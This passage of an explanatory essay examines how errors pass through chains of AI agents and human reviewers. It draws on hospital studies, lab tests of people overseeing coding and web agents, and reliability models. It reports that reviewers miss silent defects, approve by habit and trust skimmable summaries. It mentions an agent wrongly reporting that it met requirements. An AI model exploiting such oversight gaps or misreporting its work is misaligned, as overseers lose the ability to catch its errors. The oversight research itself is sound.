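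Critics also object that the methods produce few probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities are meaningful only for random failures, and that neither software nor people fail randomly in the required sense. They point to an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

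Their reply is too sweeping for AI agents and human checkers, whose error rates can often be measured on a stable mix of cases. For example, Zhao and colleagues used an error rate to predict fairly well how often GPT-6 Astra would complete a chain of calculations. The reply is more convincing for a flaw such as the missing report to the insurance reviewer, because no test of the individual agents would give the probability of that flaw.

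But once STPA has found the flaw, the insurer can estimate how often it will cause an overpayment. If 2% of claims receive an advance, and the summary is already out of date in 90% of those, then 1.8% of claims (0.02 × 0.90) will be overpaid. That is more than the 1.2% of claims in which the reviewer misses an error by the coverage agent, so the insurer might do better to fix the missing feedback first.

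## How well do people catch errors that reach them through a chain?

The insurance reviewer's 60% catch rate is invented. Researchers have measured how well real people catch errors in hospitals, in laboratory tests with AI agents and at an X-ray facility, but the results vary too much for any single number to replace the 60%.

### Drug errors in two Boston hospitals

In a hospital, a physician writes a drug order, a clerk copies it onto a medication sheet, a pharmacist dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it to the patient. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, traced errors through this chain in 11 units of two Boston hospitals over six months. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. They counted only errors that had injured a patient or could have, and found 334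 in 264 incidents.

| Stage | Errors | Intercepted before causing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's order | 130 | 63 (48%) |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 (33%) |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Administration by a nurse | 126 | 2 (2%) |

A companion paper on the same project, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), puts the last figure at 0%.

Late errors escape mainly because nobody is left to catch them. A pharmacist and a nurse can still catch a wrong order, but a wrong setting on an infusion pump affects the patient directly, and most nurses worked alone most of the time. The figures for wrong doses, which occur at both ends of the chain, support this explanation. Staff intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that physicians ordered, but only two of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug.

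Nurses made 86% of all interceptions, but almost nobody checked their work. The insurer's payment agent is also at the end of its chain, with almost nobody to check it. Drug administration, the last stage, isn't especially reliable. *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, a later overview, estimates that errors occur in about 7% of prescriptions and 19% of opportunities for an administration error.

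One of the counting rules exaggerates how much more often early errors were intercepted than late ones. If a physician ordered an overdose and the patient received it, Leape and colleagues recorded errors at ordering, dispensing and administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse could each have prevented it. So a nurse who missed a physician's mistake added an unintercepted administration error to the count, while a nurse who caught one added nothing. But only 55 incidents involved more than one stage. Even if we remove an administration error from each, 71 administration errors remain, of which at most two were intercepted.

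The 48% for physicians' orders only approximates a catch rate. It excludes harmless errors and may miss errors that physicians noticed and corrected in their own orders.

The study also shows how several checks can fail together. At one hospital, staff were supposed to check every order for allergies at each stage, and as many as six people might record an allergy in the patient's file. But no single place reliably held this information, and the pharmacy knew only about allergies noted in the orders, so one missing note could defeat several checks. About a third of the orders for drugs to which patients had known allergies got through.

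Errors made early in a chain aren't always caught. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* traced 60 errors with cancer drugs. All 25 that began when a doctor prescribed or transcribed the drug reached the patient, and 18 of these were overdoses. *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward* found that staff at an Ethiopian hospital in 2022 had intercepted only about 2% of 491 errors. These studies collected errors in different ways, so we can't compare the percentages directly, but the Boston figures clearly don't apply to every hospital.

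### Checking code that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded in a laboratory what checkers looked at before they missed an error, which hospital records seldom show. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent" defect that the tests didn't detect. Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their work, but were warned in the instructions that passing didn't guarantee correct code.

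Participants readily recognised faulty code when the tests failed. They did much worse with silent defects, fixing 28 of 71 (39%).

| What happened to the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
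| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. The hard part was thinking of the right test, and some participants left that to the agent that had made the mistake by asking it to check its own code.

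Participants recognised the defect in 32 of 71 cases (45%), whether or not they fixed it. They fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Self-described beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. But they probably spent some of the extra time on repairs, so requiring everyone to spend ten minutes wouldn't necessarily lead them to deal with more defects.

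Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round, before this feedback, and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, reviewers of mostly reliable agents would tend to be less careful, because they will usually have just seen a correct result.

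### A better interface and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch more errors when the evidence is easier to find. The study used an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers they used a standard interface, which showed screenshots and a log of the agent's actions. For the other four, the interface also listed the task's requirements, marked as met, contradicted or unknown, and the agent's assumptions. Both lists linked to the relevant evidence.

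With the new interface, participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, down from 271 with the standard interface. Their overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from right answers, of which they accepted all 24 with the new interface and 22 with the standard one.

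Their confidence changed more, as these averages on a seven-point scale show.

| Judgement | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People using the standard interface were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but this difference disappeared with the new interface. This would matter to an insurer that had a colleague recheck the approvals its reviewer was least sure about, because low confidence would no longer help identify her mistakes. However, people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

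Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. They wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick, which made the error look more credible to the reviewer. A checklist based on independent evidence might work better, but they didn't test one.

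In an earlier study in the same paper, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The two designs used different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

### Who caught whose errors at an X-ray facility?

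In teams of people and AI agents, the agents can also catch people's errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined three experiments in which one scientist and a team of AI agents used an X-ray beam to map thin films of nanoparticles. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and divided the work among four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and displayed the results. All the agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8.

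The team kept every message, and an AI system later searched them for corrections and found 392. The table combines the three experiments and excludes 36 corrections of errors that no message had introduced.

| Error introduced by | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by a specialist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 2 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Lead agent | 27 | 88 | 75 | 190 |
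| Specialists | 26 | 66 | 53 | 145 |

Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. Most of the 21 were slips, such as giving the wrong data folder or a value off by a factor of ten. In one case the scientist said that no data had been collected yet, and the lead agent pointed to files on the disk. The agents were strongest at searching code and logs. The scientist caught 53 of the agents' 335 errors, often by seeing from a plot that the result made no scientific sense. For example, the scientist noticed that the software had fitted orientations to data without valid peaks.

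They also made nearly all the repairs. In 146 cases, only someone's belief needed correcting, and the scientist personally made just one of the other repairs.

Specialists caught 59% of the lead agent's errors in the second experiment, compared with 30% in the first and 25% in the third. The lead agent had less room for its working record in the second experiment, so the software condensed the record 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the difference, and report that specialists corrected many of the lead agent's statements about the specialists' own programs.

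The table includes only errors that somebody eventually caught, so none of these figures is a catch rate. The scientist could have made another 20 errors that nobody noticed. The table would be the same, but the agents would have caught less than half of the total. The comparison between people and agents is also limited because the experiments involved only one scientist, who wrote less than 1% of the text.

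The labels seem fairly reliable. Claude Opus 5.5 produced them, and two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of the reconstructed corrections, including who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 sampled corrections.

### When noticing an error isn't enough

A checker also has to be able to do something about an error. In the Boston hospitals, a physician might rebuff a nurse or pharmacist who questioned an order. The hospitals had some procedures for such conflicts, but many nurses and pharmacists didn't know about them or thought they didn't work. Leape and colleagues attributed four errors to this problem.

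In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used a web agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

In the drone experiment described earlier, published by Demir and colleagues in 2021, some participants deferred to their supposed AI teammate, blaming themselves when it failed. Cooke, one of the researchers, attributes this to people expecting more of an autonomous teammate. The participants were also new to the task, which gave them a reason to doubt themselves. But some of the teams that gave up on the teammate may have had no alternative, because they could work around a failed display but couldn't take the photograph without the teammate.

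### What do developers check at work?

People in an experiment know somebody is watching them, and they have few other demands on their time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

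The developers put a lot of effort into preventing errors. They restricted what agents could do, drafted plans with them and broke work into small tasks. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly, and did most of their checking afterwards. One read and approved every line of code. Others relied on shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
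- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

These shortcuts save time, but the laboratory studies show how they can fail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, every silent defect passed the supplied tests, and people accepted wrong answers from the web agent because its process looked reasonable. People who trust an agent on unfamiliar subjects also check least where they are least able to notice a mistake by chance.

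One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their reports agreed. The added confidence is sensible only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

Correcting an error also creates more work. When developers asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. A reviewer who sends work back several times may therefore check each new version less carefully. The interviews can't show whether this happens or how many errors the developers missed. They took place in July and August 2025, when developers were working with much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

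### Errors that several agents have altered

Both laboratory experiments tested one person reviewing one agent's output. In a longer chain, the person may face an error that several agents have reworded, explained or built on, and there is much less evidence about how well people catch such errors. The hospital studies followed errors through several people, but no AI agents took part. The X-ray study had several agents, but its records don't include the errors that everybody missed. None of these studies planted a known error early in a chain of AI agents, let the agents pass it on, and measured how often a person at the end caught it.

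One case from the X-ray study comes close. The scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the team was using this setting. But the program that chose the positions kept them on a 0.05 mm grid. The lead agent's confirmation made this error harder to suspect, but it was easy to see in a plot that another agent had made, and the scientist discovered it there. The specialist responsible for the program then corrected it.

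So errors can become harder or easier to catch as they pass through more agents. In the insurance chain, the extraction agent might turn a wrong room count into a fluent sentence that nobody would question. The coverage agent might then add a hotel bill so out of proportion to a small leak that the reviewer investigates. Whether she catches more or fewer errors overall would depend on how often each happens and on whether she can see the original record.

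The laboratory catch rates are therefore less useful to the insurer than they seem. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 45% of silent defects. If the insurer's reviewer caught 45% of the coverage agent's errors instead of 60%, wrong approvals would rise only from 7.0% to 7.5% of claims. Most wrong approvals come from earlier errors by the clerk and the extraction agent, and the experiments didn't measure how well people catch those.

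## How should a person be represented inside the chain?

In the insurance example, we have so far modeled the reviewer as a filter that stops 60% of the errors she can see, whatever the circumstances. This keeps the arithmetic easy, but a real reviewer decides how much evidence she needs before she rejects a decision. That amount depends on how often she expects errors, how much time she has, and what she thinks of the agents and colleagues who handled the claim before her. All of these can shift when the insurer changes the chain, so a catch rate measured in one chain may be wrong for another.

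### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person can tell wrong decisions from right ones and how readily they reject decisions in general. The same measures apply to a person, a machine or both together (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000, *Fuzzy signal detection theory*), so the theory suits chains that mix people and AI agents.

Suppose each claim leaves the reviewer with an impression, on a numerical scale, that something is wrong. For right decisions, the impressions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong decisions, the mean is higher by d′, her sensitivity. She rejects a decision if the impression exceeds her threshold k, so

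catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d′ = 1.9 and k = 1.645, she catches 60% of wrong decisions and rejects 5% of right ones. She can catch more by lowering k, but then she also rejects more right decisions. To avoid that trade-off the insurer has to raise d′, for example by giving her better evidence.

The threshold with the lowest average cost is

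k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − e)/e × F/M],

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed error. The reviewer's threshold of 1.645 is the best one if 3% of decisions are wrong and a missed error costs about 8.6 times as much as a false alarm. The table keeps her sensitivity and these costs fixed, and lets her adjust her threshold as errors become rarer.

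| Decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions she catches | Right decisions she rejects | Claims with an error she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 60% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 37% | 1.3% | 0.63% |
| 0.3% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

If the coverage agent made a tenth as many errors, wrong approvals would fall only to about a fifth of their current level, because the reviewer would approve more readily.

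Factory inspectors show a similar pattern. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) reports that inspectors caught between 30% and 90% of defects, with the lower figures typical where 1% of items or fewer were defective. Without the false-alarm rate, a researcher can't tell whether the inspectors raised their thresholds or paid less attention, which would lower d′.

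Both numbers can be estimated from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test of a web agent. With the standard interface, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 right ones, which implies a d′ of about 1.5 and a threshold of about 1.4. Because half the answers were wrong, the best threshold would have been about 0.75 if both kinds of mistake were equally serious. Participants leaned towards approval even though errors were common, but 48 judgements are too few for a precise estimate.

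### A person who follows an automated monitor

In factories, cockpits and power plants, the person often looks closely only after a machine raises an alarm. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) call this role the alerted monitor and analyse it using signal detection theory.

The insurer can't choose an automated monitor's threshold without considering the reviewer, as a calculation shows. Suppose the monitor screens every coverage decision, and the reviewer examines only those it flags. The two have the same sensitivity but use independent evidence, and the reviewer adjusts her threshold to the share of alerts that turn out to be real.

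| | Cautious monitor | Sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions it flags | 60% | 95% |
| Right decisions it flags | 5% | 40% |
| Claims she has to examine | 7% | 42% |
| Alerts that are real | 27% | 7% |
| Flagged errors she catches | 94% | 76% |
| All errors caught | 56% | 72% |

If her catch rate were fixed at 60%, the last row would be 36% and 57%. Both figures are too low because errors are more common among flagged claims, which makes her more willing to reject those claims. The sensitive monitor catches more errors overall, but she has six times as much work with it.

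Real people may adjust less sensibly. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, they tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice would help. If 93% of alerts are false, the reviewer may start dismissing them without looking, and the sensitive monitor could then do worse than the cautious one.

### When two people miss the same error

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have long needed to estimate how much one person's errors depend on another's. Swain and Guttmann's handbook, published in final form in 1983, describes a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). It starts with p, the probability that the second person errs when working alone, and raises it if the first person has erred. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, which sets the size of the increase. The last two columns of the table show how often both reviewers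 miss an error if each has the same miss rate p when working alone.

| Dependence | Second person's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss (p = 40%) | Both miss (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 16.0% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 17.2% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 19.4% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 40.0% | 1% |

The level of dependence assumed between two reviewers changes their joint error rate by a factor of at most 2.5 if both are mediocre, but by a factor of 100 if both are excellent. An analyst who claims a very low joint error rate is therefore mostly making a claim about dependence.

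The three middle levels of dependence lie about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from independence to certain failure. Swain and Guttmann chose these values because they gave believable answers, and they acknowledge that much of the handbook rests on judgement. They advise choosing a higher level when two tasks are close together in time, place or purpose, or when the two people have similar training and status. They call zero dependence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

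One experiment that Swain and Guttmann cite allows a rough check of THERP's predictions. Inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. The second inspection missed about 73% of the defects that the first had missed. THERP predicts 61% for moderate dependence and 78% for high. Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to work less well in an ordinary plant, where the third checker tends to regard the job as pointless. They recommend assuming that a second checker misses half of what the first missed and that any further checkers catch nothing more.

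*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that the formulas conflict with the laws of probability unless both people have the same error rate. Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of errors and another misses 10%. At most 10% of errors can get past both, but the formula for high dependence gives 0.40 × 0.55 = 22%.

The conflict arises from treating p as the second reviewer's overall miss rate. In THERP, p is her miss rate when she works alone. With that definition the formulas are consistent, but they imply that she will miss 25% of errors overall when she works after the first reviewer. An insurer that measures her miss rate on the job and then applies THERP will count the dependence twice.

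Herberger and Boring instead place high dependence halfway between independence and the largest overlap that the two overall rates allow. In that case, 7% of errors would get past both reviewers. Herberger and Boring also allow for negative dependence, in which one error makes the next less likely. For example, an operator who has failed to start one pump may take more care with the second. Swain and Guttmann knew about this effect but left it out because they thought it rare in nuclear plants.

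*A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)* instead derives dependence from its causes, which suits the insurance chain better. In the earlier example where every reviewer found policy exclusions harder to check than arithmetic, 28.3% of errors got past both reviewers, almost exactly the THERP figure for high dependence. But if the insurer had known only that dependence was "high", it would not have known to hire a specialist in exclusions.

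### Less time for each claim

The reviewer's time limits how many claims she can check properly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time that a proper review takes, and C is the time available. The insurance reviewer reaches this limit at 48 claims a day if each takes ten minutes. If faster agents send her more, she must leave some unchecked or spend less time on each.

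Suppose she has the same chance each minute of finding an error she has not yet found, and she catches 60% of coverage errors in ten minutes. In t minutes she then catches 1 − 0.4^(t/10) of them. Coverage errors still occur in 3% of claims.

| Claims per day | Minutes per claim | Catch rate | Coverage errors approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 96 | 5 | 37% | 1.8 |
| 240 | 2 | 17% | 6.0 |

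Five times as many claims lead to ten times as many missed errors. The shape of this curve is an assumption, but there is evidence that lack of time affects real reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours per application when they were promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A model with a fixed catch rate would have predicted no change.

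Time pressure can also change which outputs people choose to review. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a model in which every minute spent checking one output delays all the tasks waiting behind it. As the queue grows, checking delays more tasks, so an output needs to look riskier before it is worth checking. The model also implies that people should check more when a missed error would do more harm or when review is more effective.

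Wang and Pinto cite evidence that people also perform worse when they have too little to do. The catch rate may therefore be highest at some intermediate load, which the insurer would have to find by measurement.

### Trust that spreads between agents

A person who works with several agents may judge them as a group rather than separately. In experiments by Keller, Rice and colleagues, one faulty aid lowered people's reliance on other aids. In a chain, such system-wide trust means that a bad extraction agent could change how the reviewer treats a good coverage agent.

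The signal detection model can show how many more mistakes a reviewer makes when she treats different agents as equally reliable. Suppose two coverage agents each decide 100 claims, and the first gets 10% wrong and the second 1%. A reviewer who judges them separately sets a low threshold for rejecting the first agent's decisions and a high one for the second's. On average, she misses 2.4 errors and rejects 16 right decisions. A reviewer who assumes both have the average error rate of 5.5% misses 3.1 errors and rejects 18 right decisions. She does worse on both counts because she checks the first agent too leniently and the second too strictly.

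The insurer could help by showing each agent's record separately, but only if it knows how often each agent is wrong. It should also expect the reviewer's behaviour towards every agent to change after one fails badly. A model with a separate, constant catch rate for each agent would not capture this change.

### People who introduce errors

People can also start errors, and those in written instructions are among the most damaging because they affect every case to which the instruction applies, while a slip in handling one case usually affects only that case. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone writing a procedure leaves out an intended item 0.3% of the time and gets an included item wrong about as often. If such errors are independent, a claims manual with 50 items has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

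Vague instructions cause a similar problem. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking her own tax return. If she waits a day and repeats the sums without looking at her earlier work, her arithmetic slips will be nearly independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, she will probably misread it the same way again. Similarly, if the insurer's manual covers "affected rooms" without saying whether a damp hallway counts, the coverage agent and the reviewer may both misread the phrase in the same way, and the reviewer will then miss the error.

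People sometimes "correct" things that were right. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician has a 1% chance of setting up his test equipment wrongly before he calibrates three instruments. If he does, the first instrument appears to be off, so he adjusts it. When the second appears to be off too, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that he becomes suspicious and rechecks his equipment. Otherwise he miscalibrates the third as well. All three end up wrong in 0.1% of cases, a thousand times as often as if he had an independent 1% chance of miscalibrating each one.

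The reviewer could do similar damage when she rejects correct decisions. Once the coverage agent is rarely wrong, she can add more errors than she removes, like the imperfect checkers in the reliability calculations. So a reviewer who approves more readily as agents improve isn't necessarily careless, and an insurer that pressed her to reject more decisions could make the results worse.

### Do AI agents make people worse at overseeing them?

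So far the reviewer's underlying skill has stayed constant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents erodes it. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moments when they have to step in.

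Mitchell and colleagues think the design of current agents makes this worse. A user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's steps, and she often gets so many permission requests that she stops reading them. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can follow. Developers may then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, which rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim. In signal detection terms, her sensitivity falls, her threshold rises, and the agent's output changes in ways that reinforce both.

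The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its steps is uneven. The tedium of approving requests is well documented. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own accounts and on a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM, which isn't the same as overseeing an agent. They describe the training loop only as a possibility, and cite no study that followed the same overseers for months and found them catching fewer errors.

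One objection they discuss is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while its plan is still unfolding. That is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people get worse at overseeing them over time. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader's judgement, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session.

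Their remedies include breaks, regular practice without the agent, and asking the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. Some of these take time. If recording her judgement lengthened each review from 10 to 15 minutes, the insurance reviewer could check 32 claims a day instead of 48.

They also recommend planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds a comparison between what reviewers catch under their normal load and what they would catch with enough time. If reviewers do much better with more time, the insurer should reduce their workload before retraining them.

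Planted errors may also change the behaviour they measure. If 0.3% of decisions are wrong and the insurer plants errors in another 2.7% of claims, 3% of the claims the reviewer checks contain errors. The signal detection model then predicts that she will catch 60% of errors instead of 17%, provided she can't tell planted errors from real ones. But she will also raise more false alarms and spend time on invented problems, and staff may feel spied on. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such data to judge employees instead of supporting them.

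### The case for reviewing fewer claims

If the reviewer can't check every claim thoroughly, she could check some thoroughly and let the others through. With 96 claims a day, she catches 37% of the errors if she spends five minutes on each claim. If she instead spends ten minutes on each claim in a randomly chosen half, she catches 60% of the errors in that half and none in the other, or 30% overall. Checking half the claims catches more errors than checking them all only if that half contains more than 61% of the errors.

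An agent's stated confidence is one way to choose which cases a person reviews. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. The half of the audits that Claude Sonnet 5 was less confident about contained about 70% of its errors, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4 and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the insurance example's standard, selective review would help with Claude Sonnet 5, make almost no difference with GPT-5.4 and do harm with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

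Chatrath and colleagues then looked for the smallest share of audits that people would have to review for the combined system to be right at least 76% of the time. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but people had to review 29.6% of audits with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4. An insurer that compared only the agents' accuracy would miss that GPT-5.4 requires about a third more review.

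No clinician actually reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of whatever they receive, using

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate. The assumption is a fixed human rate again, and an optimistic one, because the system deliberately sends people the harder cases. They do report how far h could fall before a system no longer met the target with statistical confidence: to 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. A system that needs less review also depends less on how good the reviewers are.

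Selective review also makes the reviewer reject claims more readily, because errors are more common among the selected claims and the reviewer has more reason to expect them. A model with a fixed rate leaves out this advantage.

But an agent's confidence can't reveal an error it has no way to notice. If the extraction agent writes "2 rooms" when the record says one, the coverage agent may be justifiably confident in a decision based on the wrong summary. Most of the wrong approvals in the insurance chain begin this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore proposes human review for actions that are novel, irreversible, high-impact or low-confidence. The insurer would send its largest payments to the reviewer however sure the coverage agent was. It would also have to give her the original record as well as the summary.

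## Which system designs stop errors from growing?

Giving the reviewer the original record lets her catch more kinds of error, but she still has only ten minutes for each claim. The insurer can also redesign the chain around her by having several agents do the same step, checking their work against independent evidence, passing on more information at each handoff, and limiting the harm from errors that survive.

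### Voting on each step

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), von Neumann studied how a machine could compute reliably when each part sometimes fails. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed this was possible because animal brains perform long chains of computation with noisy components. His method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires and cleans up the bundle at intervals, using a small circuit that *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) calls the restoring organ. For example, the circuit might reduce the share of wrong wires in a bundle from just under 5% to under 2%.

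The simplest such circuit is a gate that outputs the majority of three inputs. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, and the gate itself errs with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With inputs that are wrong 5% of the time and a voting gate that errs 1% of the time, the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. More voting can't push this below 1%, because the last gate still errs. According to *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009), voting stops helping altogether once the gates err one time in six. An insurer that runs three extraction agents should therefore count their votes with ordinary software, since a fourth AI agent that merges the summaries could add errors.

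*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to LLMs. Its system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models that other researchers had tested in 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks.

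MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent, which sees only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which becomes the next agent's input. For each move, the system collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p and all its mistakes are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

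1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table applies this formula to agents that err once in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short responses.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

With k = 3 and a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

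The system also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Agents that wrote more than about 700 tokens had usually become confused, and about 10% of their answers were wrong. Few responses were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. That number was higher than independent errors would produce. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

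Splitting the task so finely also makes voting affordable. If each agent had to produce 1,000 moves, two agents would agree only if their whole sequences matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the extra failed attempts would make each move about 2.7 times as expensive at the same error rate. With 10,000 moves per agent, it would be about 22,000 times as expensive.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short prompt can hold everything an agent needs, two answers can be checked for an exact match, and the starting position is correct. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so they tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not devise one. They acknowledge that a simple program could solve the puzzle. In early, much smaller experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had agents divide up the problem themselves, with promising results.

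Voting also fails on any step where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If agents are right 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Suppose half of the coverage agent's errors are arithmetic slips that vary from run to run, and half are policy exclusions that it overlooks every time. Voting would remove nearly all the slips but none of the overlooked exclusions, so the agent's error rate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and the step would take slightly more than three times as much computation. Voting also wouldn't catch the clerk's wrong room count, because every voter would accept it.

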